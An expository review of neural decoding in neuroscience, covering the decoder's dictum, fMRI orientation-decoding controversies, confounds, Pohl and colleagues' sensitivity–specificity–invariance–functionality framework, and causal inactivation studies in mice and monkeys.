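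The visual system would then have to smooth out the sheets. Signals pass from the retina through the primary visual cortex (V1) and the intermediate areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?*, estimate that V1 has about 30 times as many output neurons as the stage that feeds it. Because these neurons respond nonlinearly, they can spread the manifolds out into extra dimensions, as neuron 3 did with the corners of the square.

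The brain can smooth the sheets without discarding position or angle. If the two sheets end up flat and aligned, one weighted sum can identify the face while another gives its angle. DiCarlo and Cox therefore object to the textbook ideal of an IT neuron that responds to one object however it appears, because a population of such neurons would identify the object but lose everything else about the view.

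The best-known evidence comes from *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Hung, Kreiman and colleagues, 2005). Two monkeys looked at 77 greyscale pictures in eight categories, including faces, vehicles and food. Using activity from 256 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a linear decoder chose the right category 94% of the time, against 12.5% by chance, and the right picture 72% of the time, against 1.3%. When the team trained a decoder on pictures at one size and position and tested it at others, accuracy dropped by less than 10%. A single 12.5-millisecond slice of activity, in which a site usually produced no more than two spikes, still gave 70% accuracy on categories. But the team recorded the sites one after another and combined them as if they were independent, so these figures do not reflect any noise shared between neurons.

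More flexible decoders did no better than the linear one, as expected if the information in these recordings was already explicit. However, a flexible decoder may also do no better because it needs more training data.

The comparison with early visual cortex was weaker. DiCarlo and Cox report that the same decoders fail on a V1 population of equal size, but that population was simulated. Matching the number of neurons is also a problem, because V1 neurons respond to small parts of the visual field, and a few hundred of them may miss the parts that distinguish two objects. The decoder would then fail because the sample lacked the information, even if V1 as a whole had it in a form the decoder could use. A flexible decoder that succeeded on the same V1 recordings where a linear one failed would be better evidence of tangling.

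Later studies recorded from both of the areas they compared. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* found that IT was consistently better than V4 at distinguishing letters and words in monkeys with no training in reading. The advantage held for all three letter sizes, so it was not simply due to V4 neurons responding to smaller parts of the visual field. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* compared V1 with a later area called LL. LL neurons typically carried two to four times as much information as V1 neurons for telling objects apart despite changes in their appearance. That was only a few thousandths of a bit per neuron, but linear decoders applied to whole populations also showed a steep increase from V1 to LL.

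A population of sites in an intermediate area can make some features explicit even when no single site does. Most sites in V4 respond more to natural textures than to noise, but a change in contrast can cancel the difference. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* found that a linear decoder could distinguish faint textures from high-contrast noise by combining sites that differed in how strongly they preferred texture.

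How the brain does the untangling is less settled. DiCarlo and colleagues favoured a mostly one-way sweep through the visual areas, after which the object's identity can be read from IT about 100 milliseconds after the picture appears. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical...*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) looked for pictures that monkeys recognize better than artificial networks without feedback loops. IT activity that could support the monkeys' behaviour took about 30 milliseconds longer to emerge for these pictures. The delay suggests that harder pictures need extra rounds of processing, so an object can be implicit in IT at first and become explicit shortly afterwards.

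### Choosing the reader

One objection to all these measures is that the analyst chooses the class of readers. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes V-information as "observer-relative", and a small change to the observer can greatly change how much information is extracted. Suppose a reader draws the same line as the hard threshold in the edge example, but reports how often there is an edge on each side, which is two-thirds of the time on one side and never on the other. This reader extracts 0.31 bits from neurons 1 and 2, while a logistic readout extracts none and a four-row table extracts 1 bit. So an analyst could describe the edge as missing, partly available or fully available in the same data by choosing a different reader.

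The 0.31 bits are also an average over trials, some of which have negative values. When both halves are bright, the reader assigns the correct answer a probability of only one-third, so that trial counts as −0.58 bits.

The objection also applies to minimum description length, because someone has to choose the language for describing decoders. Switching between general-purpose languages changes the total description length by at most a fixed number of bits. That number becomes unimportant with unlimited data, but it may be large compared with the few hundred answers in a brain experiment.

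V-information depends on the class of readers, but once that class is fixed it is objective, just as grass is objectively food for a cow and not for a person. The analyst therefore has to justify the choice of class. Choosing the most powerful class available would defeat the purpose, because a strong enough decoder could recognize faces directly from retinal activity, and its success would then be due to the decoder. *Invariant visual object recognition* makes the related criticism that, in computer models of vision, a powerful decoder at the end can hide the failure of the model's own units to respond consistently to an object from different views.

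The main argument for weighted sums is that neurons can compute them. According to DiCarlo and Cox, a thresholded sum over weighted synapses is a single, biologically plausible processing step. A neuron also adds up its inputs in parallel, so summing 500 takes little longer than summing five. Behaviour provides some support too. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates...*, measured how well people did on 64 recognition tests and found that weighted sums of IT activity predicted which tests people would find hard. However, a reader other than a weighted sum could make the same prediction if it had similar strengths and weaknesses.

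In some respects a linear decoder is too powerful to stand in for a neuron. It can give any recorded cell a positive or negative weight, while most real neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit them all. Subtracting 2r₃ in the edge example would probably require an extra inhibitory cell. The experimenter also trains the decoder with correct labels, which downstream neurons do not receive. Hung and colleagues accordingly claim only that the brain could easily implement their readout, not that it does. The decoder's dictum, the inference from what a decoder can extract to what the brain represents, requires the stronger claim that the brain does implement such a readout.

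In other respects a linear decoder is too weak, because a neuron can do more than add up its inputs. Most of those inputs arrive on branches called dendrites, which can process them first. Albert Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded from human cortical tissue that surgeons had removed from patients, and found electrical spikes in the dendrites that were strongest when the input was just above threshold and weaker when it was larger. In their simulations, a single neuron with such dendrites could compute XOR, responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) simulated a cortical neuron in detail and needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate its millisecond-by-millisecond behaviour.

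Even neurons that only add their inputs and apply a threshold could compute XOR in two steps, and the brain takes many steps. With enough neurons and steps, a circuit could extract almost any information that is present, so "explicit" would mean little more than "decodable in principle". Limiting the reader to one step avoids this problem, but then whether information counts as explicit depends on where that step begins. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that the same processing counts as decoding or encoding depending on which region a researcher is studying. For example, neuron 3 is part of the reader if the researcher records only neurons 1 and 2, but part of the code if the researcher records all three.

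These difficulties weaken comparisons between areas less than they weaken claims about a single area. If the same linear decoder does better on IT than on V4, with well-matched recordings, the activity in the two areas must differ somehow, whether or not any neuron works like the decoder. But whether an area makes a feature explicit for the brain depends on what its neurons connect to. If neurons 1 and 2 both connect to a dendrite like those Gidon and colleagues described, the edge may be explicit for the receiving cell without neuron 3. If the receiving cell just adds its inputs, the edge is implicit, even though recordings from neurons 1 and 2 could be identical in both cases.

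## Does successful decoding show what the brain represents?

Many researchers treat a successful decoder as evidence about the brain's own code, though they rarely know everything that the neurons they record connect to. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the *decoder's dictum*: if someone can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. Like deCharms and Zador, they require a representation to have a function as well as informational content.

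Ritchie and colleagues argue that the dictum is false and give examples of scientists relying on it. In 2007, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Peter Bandettini defined decoding as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity". Hung and colleagues, despite their caution about the brain's own readout, wrote that their approach could characterize the information "represented in a cortical area".

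Some decoding studies draw conclusions that don't depend on the dictum. Stephenie Harrison and Frank Tong (2009) decoded from the primary visual cortex (V1) what volunteers were holding in memory, which suggests that V1 helps keep the information available. This conclusion is about which areas take part in a task, so it can be true whatever the decoded pattern represents.

### The case for the dictum

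Researchers seldom spell out why they accept the dictum, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the argument for it:

1. If a decoder can distinguish two experimental conditions, the activity contains information about them.
2. If a population of neurons represents a feature, some procedure must be able to decode the feature from the population's activity.
3. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature in a format that the rest of the system can use.
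4. Linear decoders are similar enough to the brain's own readout that whatever they extract is in a usable format.
5. Successful linear decoding is therefore good evidence that the activity represents the feature.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but it leaves open which difference between the conditions the decoder is using. If every cat picture in an experiment were darker than every dog picture, a decoder could succeed by using brightness alone.

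The second premise goes from representation to decodability, but the dictum needs an inference from decodability to representation. Past rainfall can be decoded from tree rings, for example, but the rings don't represent rainfall for the tree. Many neuroscientists accept the third premise, which is a definition, and Ritchie and colleagues would grant something like it. The definition still requires the information to be in a usable format, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that linear decoders resemble the brain's readout.

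Most researchers would already reject the dictum if it were extended to more flexible decoders. Ritchie and colleagues credit Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong with first warning that a nonlinear decoder's success may reflect the algorithm's abilities rather than the tuning of neurons. Ritchie and colleagues call even linear decoders "informationally greedy", since they can exploit differences that the brain does not use. Decoders of fMRI data also differ from neurons in their input, since no neuron receives voxels.

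### Orientation in the primary visual cortex

The tilt of a line is a good test case because neuroscientists know a lot about how V1 responds to it. Many V1 neurons fire most for lines of a particular orientation, and neurons with similar preferences are grouped in columns. In humans, the preferences cycle through all orientations about every 2 millimetres.

In *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, Kamitani and Tong (2005) used fMRI to predict which of eight orientations a volunteer was seeing on each trial. In the same year, John-Dylan Haynes and Geraint Rees decoded the orientation of stripes that volunteers could not consciously see. Both results were surprising because a voxel two or three millimetres wide covers columns of neurons tuned to all the different orientations, and their responses should roughly cancel out.

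The first explanation was uneven sampling. By chance, a voxel might contain slightly more cells that prefer upright lines, or its blood vessels might lie closer to some columns than to others. Suppose one voxel's average responses to two orientations differ by a fifth of the standard deviation of its noise. A decoder using this voxel alone would be right about 54% of the time. A decoder using a weighted sum of 100 such voxels with independent noise would be right about 84% of the time. If this explanation were correct, fMRI decoders would be detecting signals from the columns themselves, even though the columns are narrower than a voxel.

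Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, proposed a different source for the orientation signal. V1 is laid out as a map of the visual field, and they found that voxels tend to respond most strongly to lines pointing towards the centre of gaze. For example, a voxel that responds to a spot directly above the centre tends to favour vertical lines, while one that responds to a spot directly to the side tends to favour horizontal lines. This *radial bias* changes smoothly across V1, so a scanner can detect it without resolving any columns.

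To test whether the bias was enough for decoding, they grouped voxels by their position on the map and averaged each group. Averaging should cancel out the accidental preferences of individual voxels, but decoding stayed well above chance even with very few groups. When they averaged the same number of voxels in random groups, accuracy fell to chance. They also removed the part of each voxel's response that its map position predicted. The remaining accuracy was no higher than they would expect from removing the map imperfectly.

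The radial bias cannot be the whole explanation, because fMRI can also distinguish clockwise from anticlockwise spirals, whose lines point equally closely towards the centre. Freeman, Heeger and Merriam (2013), in *Coarse-Scale Biases for Spirals and Orientation in Human Visual Cortex*, attribute this to other large-scale biases. When they shifted the scanner's slices by 1 millimetre, which should have changed the mix of columns in each voxel, accuracy did not fall. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013) take the opposite view in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*.

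The bias may come from the images. Most experiments show stripes through a ring-shaped window. At the top of the ring, vertical stripes run into the window's edge and horizontal ones run along it. A neuron that responds to that part of the image can respond differently to vertical and horizontal stripes because of the edge, and neighbouring neurons will share the difference because they respond to nearby parts of the image.

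Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, began by simulating V1. The simulated voxels showed a radial bias even though each one added up the responses of neurons with all orientation preferences equally. The simulation also predicted that the bias would depend on how the experimenters masked the stripes. Voxels would prefer radial lines if a pattern of rings covered parts of the stripes, and their preferences would turn by 90 degrees if a pattern of wedges did.

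Scans of thirteen volunteers confirmed the prediction. A decoder trained on stripes masked by rings did worse than chance on stripes masked by wedges, and vice versa. A decoder with no information would have scored at chance, so these errors were systematic. When the team shifted the labels by 90 degrees, accuracy rose almost to that of a decoder trained and tested with the same mask. The decoders depended on how the stripes met the mask, so they could not identify the stripes' orientation once the mask changed.

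Shrinking the voxels to 0.9 millimetres did not reveal a signal from the columns. Roth and colleagues cannot rule out a small signal from them, masked by the effect of the edges, but they conclude that the edges dominate the fMRI signal when voxels are 1 millimetre or larger.

For V1, the dictum gives the accepted answer, but the evidence that V1 represents orientation came from earlier recordings of single neurons. Successful decoding adds little to that evidence if the decoder relies on the edge of the picture. In an area without single-neuron evidence, the same reasoning could lead to a false conclusion. Roth and colleagues give a possible example. Another group decoded orientation from the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to V1, and took this as a sign that its neurons have orientation preferences. The stripes appeared inside a ring, so the result could be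 due to the ring's edges.

Some conclusions hold however the dispute over the source of the signal is resolved. Kamitani and Tong also showed volunteers two overlapping sets of stripes and decoded which set they were attending to. Roth and colleagues point out that attention must have changed activity in V1 for this to work, whether the scanner detected the change through columns or through a large-scale map.

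In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit and colleagues address this dispute by distinguishing what an experimenter can decode from what the brain can use. For instance, a decoder can compare voxels from opposite ends of V1 even if no neuron makes that comparison.

### Motion and the most decodable area

Someone could try to save the dictum by applying it only to the area where decoding works best. For object categories, this would correctly identify the inferior temporal cortex.

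Decoding accuracy for a feature can be lower in an area that specializes in it than in one that doesn't. V5/MT+ specializes in motion, and most of its cells are selective for direction. In V1, fewer than half of the neurons are sensitive to motion, and there are columns for orientation but not for direction. Yet Seymour and colleagues (2009) decoded motion from fMRI with 86% accuracy in V1 and 65% in V5/MT+, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Seymour and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from the difference, because the two areas may be organized differently.

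A later study by Wang and colleagues (2014) suggests why the ranking came out this way. They found a bias in how voxels respond to different directions of motion in V1 and its neighbours, but not in V5/MT+. V1 does carry information about motion, but the percentages do not show that it is the more important area for representing it. A fair comparison would need recordings that pick up the same proportion of each area's information, and fMRI does not guarantee this even when both areas contribute the same number of voxels.

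### Correlated features and confounds

Finer measurements would not solve every problem. In 2018, Vencislav Popov, Markus Ostarek and Caitlin Tenison simulated systems whose codes they knew exactly. One system represented numbers in binary, yet a model that used the numbers' decimal digits as features predicted its activity accurately. The same result from a brain area would look like evidence for a decimal code.

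Suppose seven units hold a number from 0 to 99 in binary, so that 6 is 0000110. An encoding model predicts each unit from a weighted sum, with one weight for each possible tens digit and one for each possible ones digit. The last unit is on for odd numbers, so the ones digit predicts it perfectly. The first unit is on from 64 upwards, and the tens digit alone predicts it correctly for 96 of the 100 numbers.

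Other units show the difference between the codes. The second-to-last unit is on for 6 and off for 16, but off for 4 and on for 14. Adding ten always reverses its state, so the state depends on a combination of the two decimal digits, like the edge that depended on two neurons. No weighted sum of the digits can predict it for every number. Popov and colleagues also found that their models made systematic errors despite high overall accuracy. They recommend comparing rival models and checking where their predictions fail, since a single accuracy score would hide these errors.

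A decoder can also succeed by using a confound, something that merely accompanies the feature being studied. Michael Todd, Leigh Nystrom and Jonathan Cohen (2013) showed how a confound that averages out in an ordinary fMRI analysis can still affect a decoding study. Suppose ten volunteers each apply two rules, A and B. Five find A harder and take longer over it, and the other five find B harder and take longer over it by the same amount. Averaged over the group, the difference in time is zero, and so is any difference in brain activity that comes only from taking longer.

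Now suppose a researcher trains a separate decoder for each volunteer. Each decoder can tell the rules apart from the activity that accompanies slow responses, and all ten score above chance. Averaging the scores does not cancel the effect, because a decoder can reach 60% accuracy whether its volunteer found A or B harder. The researcher might conclude that the area represents the rules, when its activity tracks only effort or time.

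In Todd, Nystrom and Cohen's own data, decoding seemed to show that the prefrontal cortex represented the rule a volunteer was following, but the result disappeared once they controlled for reaction time. Alexandra Woolgar, Polina Golland and Stefan Bode replied in 2014 that reaction time made almost no difference to rule decoding in their data. So the confound does not account for every result of this kind, but anyone who relies on such a study needs to know whether the researchers checked for it.

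Some confounds are harder to notice. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a neuroscientist who trains a decoder to distinguish pictures of living and non-living things. After her death, a colleague finds the scans and the unlabelled pictures, notices that the things pictured are either small or large, and trains a decoder for size. By coincidence, all the living things are small and all the non-living things are large. The two decoders are therefore identical except for the names of their outputs, and the data give no reason to prefer one set of names over the other.

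They argue that something similar has happened in practice. James Haxby and colleagues (2001) reported distinct patterns for faces, cats and several kinds of object, including bottles, in the ventral temporal cortex. In 2012, Talia Konkle and Aude Oliva found that activity in the same part of the brain varied with an object's real-world size, even when all the pictures were the same size. So a pattern that appears to represent bottles might instead represent things smaller than a person.

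The obvious remedy is to add large animals and small objects to the experiment. Gessell and colleagues accept this but point out that some other unnoticed property might still divide the pictures in the same way. That is true of almost any experiment, and scientists do not usually give up a conclusion because an unnamed alternative might exist. A decoding result supports one label over another only if the two labels divide the stimuli differently.

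The ambiguity also affects what counts as an error. Suppose the living/non-living decoder outputs "non-living" for a cow. The brain might have misrepresented the cow as non-living or correctly represented it as large. Or the decoder might have failed even though the participant saw the cow clearly. Gessell and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that decoding can reveal representation in the full sense, in which a state can be about something and misrepresent it.

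They describe another problem that would remain even if "represents" meant only "reliably varies with". Most decoders choose between two labels, and the probabilities they assign must add up to one. Imagine a decoder that learns to tell cats from dogs by how friendly or aloof they are. It may give each label 50% for a rabbit, which resembles both animals, and also for a teddy bear, which is not an animal. In a memory experiment, an even split could mean that the volunteer remembered both items or neither. Adding a third, neutral category helps to separate these cases, but makes it unclear which property distinguishes the neutral items from the others.

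### When decoding fails

A decoder's failure is poor evidence that the information is missing. Researchers can check what a failed decoder missed only if they know from another method what the neurons encode. Julien Dubois, Archy de Berker and Doris Tsao made this check in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (2015), which compares fMRI with recordings from individual neurons, both in macaques. They studied the face patches, small cortical areas that respond strongly to faces. According to Discover Magazine, the monkeys saw photographs of five different men.

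Both methods easily decoded the angle of the face from every patch. Neurons in the patches towards the front of the brain carried a great deal of information about the man's identity, but the fMRI decoder could not recover it. The contrast was especially clear in a patch called AL, where neurons encode both angle and identity but fMRI revealed only the angle.

Dubois and colleagues attribute the failure to how the neurons are arranged. If cells that respond most to the same angle sit close together, some voxels contain more of them than others, and the difference shows up in the scan. Cells that respond most to the same man are only weakly clustered, so most voxels contain a similar mixture and their total response barely changes from one man to another.

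The spatial arrangement may also explain why motion was easier to decode from V1 than from V5/MT+. An fMRI decoder needs differences that survive averaging over a voxel. But a downstream neuron receives its input through individual synapses, so it can be connected to the cells that prefer one man even if they are scattered among cells that prefer the others. fMRI can therefore miss information that the brain could easily use, and it can also detect large-scale differences that the brain may never use.

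Gessell and colleagues add that a decoder may fail because of the experimenter's choice of stimuli. An area might distinguish moving animals from moving objects but respond equally to still pictures of both. To interpret a failure, a researcher needs some evidence that the method would have succeeded if the area did represent the feature, such as its success with a similar feature that has a similar spatial arrangement.

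### The proposed repair

Ritchie and colleagues want neuroscientists to keep using decoding, but to test the results against behaviour, which depends on the brain's own readout, instead of assuming that a decoder works like the brain. They want a psychological model that predicts behaviour from the arrangement of the activity patterns. A correlation between decoding accuracy and people's performance is not enough, because information in a format the brain cannot use could also produce one.

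One such model comes from signal detection theory, which treats a decision as a comparison between a quantity of evidence and a threshold. Decisions should be harder and take longer when the evidence is closer to the threshold. A linear decoder also compares a score with a threshold. If one cat picture scores far above the threshold and another only just above it, the decoder labels both "cat", but a person should be slower to categorize the second. Thomas Carlson, Brendan Ritchie and colleagues found this relationship between distance from the threshold and reaction time in one study with fMRI and another with MEG.

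Another approach compares brain activity with people's judgements of similarity. Sha and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate how alike various animals and objects were, and looked for brain areas where the distances between activity patterns matched the ratings. In those areas, the patterns mostly varied along a single dimension that seemed to run from less to more animate, without a sharp division between animals and objects. A decoder trained to separate animals from objects could have scored well with or without such a division, so the comparison with people's ratings revealed something about the format of the patterns that accuracy alone would not.

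Ritchie and colleagues say that in studies like these it is implausible that the information is present but in the wrong format, because the format itself predicts behaviour. This is too confident, because distance from the boundary could predict reaction time in many areas, including ones that play no part in the decision. If some of the pictures are blurred, for example, the blur will bring the patterns for cats and dogs closer together in the retina, in V1 and in most later areas, and it will also slow people down. Comparing repeated showings of the same picture would reduce this problem by holding picture quality constant, but a lapse of attention could still weaken the pattern in one area and slow a decision that depends on another.

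The paper presents these studies as pointing in the right direction, without claiming that they settle what any area represents. The repair makes it harder to mistake an irrelevant difference for a representation, but it still relies on correlations and cannot replace an experiment that changes the activity.

### How strong the evidence is

Defenders of decoding can reply that the dictum was only ever a claim about evidence. A smoke alarm is evidence of a fire even though burnt toast sometimes sets it off. Similarly, even if orientation decoding in V1 has a misleading source, decoding could still be useful as evidence, provided that researchers combine it with anatomy, single-neuron recordings and other methods. Ritchie and colleagues agree that decoding can contribute to a case built from several methods.

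How strongly successful decoding supports the claim that a brain area represents a feature depends on how often decoding also succeeds in areas that don't represent it. Suppose a researcher starts with a 30% probability that an area represents some feature, and that decoding works in 95% of areas that do. If it also works in 70% of areas that don't, then by Bayes' rule a success raises the probability only to 37%. If it works in just 10% of them, a success raises the probability to 80%.

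Nobody has measured these rates, but the rate of misleading successes is probably high for fMRI in the visual system. Most visual areas receive information about almost everything on the screen, and a linear decoder needs only a small, consistent difference to succeed. Williams and colleagues (2008), for example, decoded the shape of objects from a part of V1 that responds to the centre of gaze, although the objects were off to the side and V1 mainly encodes simpler features than shape. They interpreted the result as a sign of feedback from other areas and did not conclude that V1 represents shape.

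Better tests can reduce how often successful decoding misleads us about what the brain represents. An orientation decoder that depended on the edges of the picture did worse than chance when Roth and colleagues changed the mask. Hung and colleagues' decoder kept working when the pictures changed size or position, which rules out many explanations based on where the edges fell. Their electrodes also recorded signals that are much closer to what a downstream neuron receives than fMRI voxel signals are. Their result is therefore considerably better evidence about the format of information in the inferior temporal cortex than an ordinary fMRI result.

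The dictum is therefore false as a general rule for decoding studies, because above-chance accuracy alone is not strong evidence of representation. A defensible weaker version is that decoding provides reasonable evidence that an area represents a feature if the decoder still works when irrelevant properties of the stimulus change, the experiment has separated the feature from its likely confounds, and there is independent reason to think that other neurons respond to the difference in activity that the decoder uses.

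## Evidence that the brain uses the information

Evidence that other neurons respond to a decodable difference comes mainly from experiments that change the activity or compare it with behaviour. Neuroscientists also look for other kinds of evidence when they claim that an area represents something. Pohl and colleagues sort the evidence for such claims into four dimensions: *sensitivity*, *specificity*, *invariance* and *functionality*. Decoding mainly tests sensitivity, while evidence that the brain uses the information falls under functionality.

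### Four dimensions and a ripe apple

In their example, a person looks at apples and decides whether to eat each one. The feature s is ripeness, r is the response of some neurons, and b is the behaviour, eating or not eating. Other features, written n, include the apple's age, its colour and the colour of its packaging.

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes:

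sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

It is 1 if the response always reveals whether the apple is ripe, and 0 if the response carries no information about ripeness. Specificity divides the same mutual information by the entropy of the response:

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

This is the share of the response's variability that ripeness explains. The rest may come from noise, arousal or other features of the apple. Invariance depends on whether the response still changes with another feature among apples of the same ripeness:

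invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

Here I(n;r|s) is the information that the response gives about n to someone who already knows s.

Suppose half the apples are ripe, 80% of the ripe ones are red and 80% of the unripe ones are green. The table shows three imaginary neurons.

| Response | Decoding accuracy for ripeness | Sensitivity | Specificity | Invariance to colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A fires for 80% of ripe apples and 20% of unripe ones, whatever their colour | 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1 |
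| Neuron B fires for every red apple and no green one | 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Neuron C fires at one of two high rates for ripe apples and one of two low rates for unripe ones, at random | 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

A decoder predicts ripeness equally well from neuron A or neuron B, although B responds only to colour. Among red apples, A still fires more often for the ripe ones, but B fires for all of them. Pohl and colleagues recommend choosing apples whose colour and ripeness vary independently.

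Neuron C shows why sensitivity and specificity need separate formulas. Its response reveals ripeness perfectly, but half of its variability is unrelated to ripeness.

A decoder's score gives only a lower bound on sensitivity, so decoding ripeness more accurately than colour does not prove that the neurons are more sensitive to ripeness. Encoding models estimate specificity in a similar way. Researchers can also test invariance by training a decoder on red apples and testing it on green ones, much as Hung and colleagues did with the size and position of pictures.

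Sensitivity cannot increase from one stage of a causal chain to the next, because of the data processing inequality. Specificity and invariance can increase, and they tend to do so along the visual system for complex features such as object category.

None of the three formulas covers functionality. A response is functional if later processes that rely on information about ripeness get it from that response. Pohl and colleagues describe two areas that would fail this requirement. Activity might spill over from r into a neighbouring area, or an area might monitor the person's behaviour and respond to the decision to eat. Activity in either area would be related to ripeness, and researchers could decode the decision from it, but neither area would have influenced the decision.

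The most direct test is to change the neural activity without changing the stimulus. In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome electrically stimulated neurons in monkeys' middle temporal area (MT), which specializes in visual motion. When they stimulated neurons that respond most to motion in a particular direction, the monkeys reported that direction more often.

Evidence that the brain uses a pattern of activity may not show what information that activity carries. Inactivating number-sensitive neurons in the parietal cortex stopped monkeys from responding to the number of items in a display, so the brain appears to use this activity. But in one fMRI study, the number that parts of the parietal cortex responded to most strongly depended on the size of the items. Pohl and colleagues note that the area may represent a mixture of number and size, at least when the task does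 not require the animal to separate them.

### Decoding across the mouse brain

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (International Brain Laboratory, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) pooled recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories to see how widely decoding succeeds during a simple decision. A visual stimulus appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to move the stimulus to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one led to a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The trained mice were right on 81% of trials.

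The paper reports recordings from 621,733 neurons, but this figure includes signals that blend several cells. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of them from 201 brain regions. The team trained a separate simple regression decoder for each combination of region and variable.

| Variable | Time window | Regions where decoding succeeded | Regions with responsive single neurons, after controls |
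|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the stimulus | First 100 ms after it appeared | 40 of 201 | 19 of 201 |
| Choice of left or right turn | Last 100 ms before the wheel moved | 172 of 201 | 120 of 201 |
| Water or noise | First 200 ms of feedback | 198 of 201 | 193 of 201 |
| Wheel speed | From 200 ms before movement to 1 second after it began | 163 of 201 | — |

Decoding accuracy varied widely between regions. On the paper's maps, it reaches about 17 percentage points above chance for the stimulus, 28 for the choice and 46 for the feedback. A perfect score would be roughly 50 points above chance, so decoding of feedback was nearly perfect in the best regions. The stimulus was easiest to decode from visual areas, though some midbrain and hindbrain regions carried it too. Choice signals were strongest in the hindbrain, midbrain and thalamus, and relatively weak in much of the cortex.

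The decoders did not control for correlations between the variables. Because the mice usually turned the wheel the correct way, a decoder for choice could succeed by picking up the stimulus. The last column comes from a stricter test, which compared trials that differed in only one variable. It found responses in fewer regions, partly because of this control and partly because it examined noisy neurons one at a time. About 0.5% of neurons responded to the side of the stimulus and 4% to the choice. Even this test could not separate responses to reward from activity related to the licking that followed. In many regions, activity rose and fell about ten times a second, in a rhythm closely related to the licking.

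Recordings cannot rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems serves a given behaviour, although the International Brain Laboratory concludes that its data do. A few regions could make the decision and send the result to all the others, which would then show choice-related activity too.

### Silencing the mouse cortex

*Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* (Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2021) combined recordings with inactivation in a similar task. Striped patterns appeared on screens to the left and right, and the mice had to turn the wheel towards the pattern with higher contrast, or hold it still if both screens were blank. The team first imaged the upper surface of the cortex in mice whose neurons glow more brightly when active.

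The researchers could use activity in the visual cortex and a frontal area called the secondary motor cortex to decode whether a pattern was present on a given side. Activity in most of the imaged cortex revealed whether the mouse was about to move, with the strongest signal in the primary motor and somatosensory areas. But the researchers could not decode from the images which way the mouse would turn the wheel, and electrode recordings revealed only a few neurons that predicted it. These decoders compared trials with the same stimuli, unlike the International Brain Laboratory's decoders.

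Next, the team silenced 52 sites one at a time by using a laser to excite inhibitory neurons, which suppressed the cells around them. Each hemisphere handles the opposite side of the visual field. When both patterns had the same contrast, silencing the visual cortex in one hemisphere reduced choices towards the opposite side by 35%, and silencing the secondary motor cortex reduced them by 22%. The mice behaved as if the pattern on that side were missing. No other sites had a clear effect on which side the mice chose. The size of the bias from silencing each site closely matched how accurately the team had decoded the pattern from it.

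The movement signal had no such relationship with behaviour. Silencing the primary motor cortex reduced the wheel's top speed by about a fifth but did not change how often the mice moved, even at almost three times the original laser power. Decoding accuracy thus predicted an area's causal importance for the stimulus but not for the decision to move, a difference that could not be seen from the accuracy scores alone.

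Timing also supports the claim that the mice used the stimulus information. Brief laser pulses to the visual cortex impaired performance until about 130 milliseconds after the pattern appeared, and pulses to the secondary motor cortex did so until about 174 milliseconds. These limits roughly coincide with when each area carried most information about the pattern.

Zatka-Haas and colleagues also built a model that added up activity from both areas in both hemispheres to predict the mouse's choice. For a left turn, the evidence was

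Z_L = α_L + v_c V_R + v_i V_L + m_c M_R + m_i M_L

V and M stand for visual and secondary motor activity, the subscripts L and R mark the left and right hemispheres, and the other terms are constants fitted to the data. The equation for a right turn is the mirror image of this one.

Under the fitted weights, activity in the right visual cortex counted in favour of a left turn and against a right turn, while activity in the right secondary motor cortex counted in favour of both, but more strongly for the left. Setting activity in the right visual cortex to zero therefore removes evidence for turning left and makes a wrong turn to the right more likely. Doing the same in the right secondary motor cortex reduces the evidence for moving at all, so the mouse should miss the pattern more often without making more wrong turns. The team fitted the weights without using any inactivation data, and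 further laser experiments gave results close to these predictions.

Inactivating a brain area gives much better evidence that the brain uses the information there than decoding accuracy does. But it tests only one site at a time. Zatka-Haas and colleagues say other areas might have compensated for a silenced motor area, or the movement signal might be spread too widely for a local inactivation to disrupt it. The importance of an area also depends on the task. In *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex*, mice had to compare the towers on their left and right, and inactivating different cortical areas impaired their use of evidence from different periods.

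### Decision signals in monkeys

A similar mismatch appeared earlier in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the monkey parietal cortex that many neuroscientists associate with decisions. While a monkey watches moving dots and decides their direction, LIP activity ramps up or down, faster when the motion is stronger. It looks as if LIP is adding up the evidence.

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared choice probability in LIP and MT. Choice probability is how well an observer could predict the monkey's choice from a neuron's response when the stimulus stays the same. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance, LIP averaged 0.70 and MT averaged 0.54, so LIP responses predicted the decision much better.

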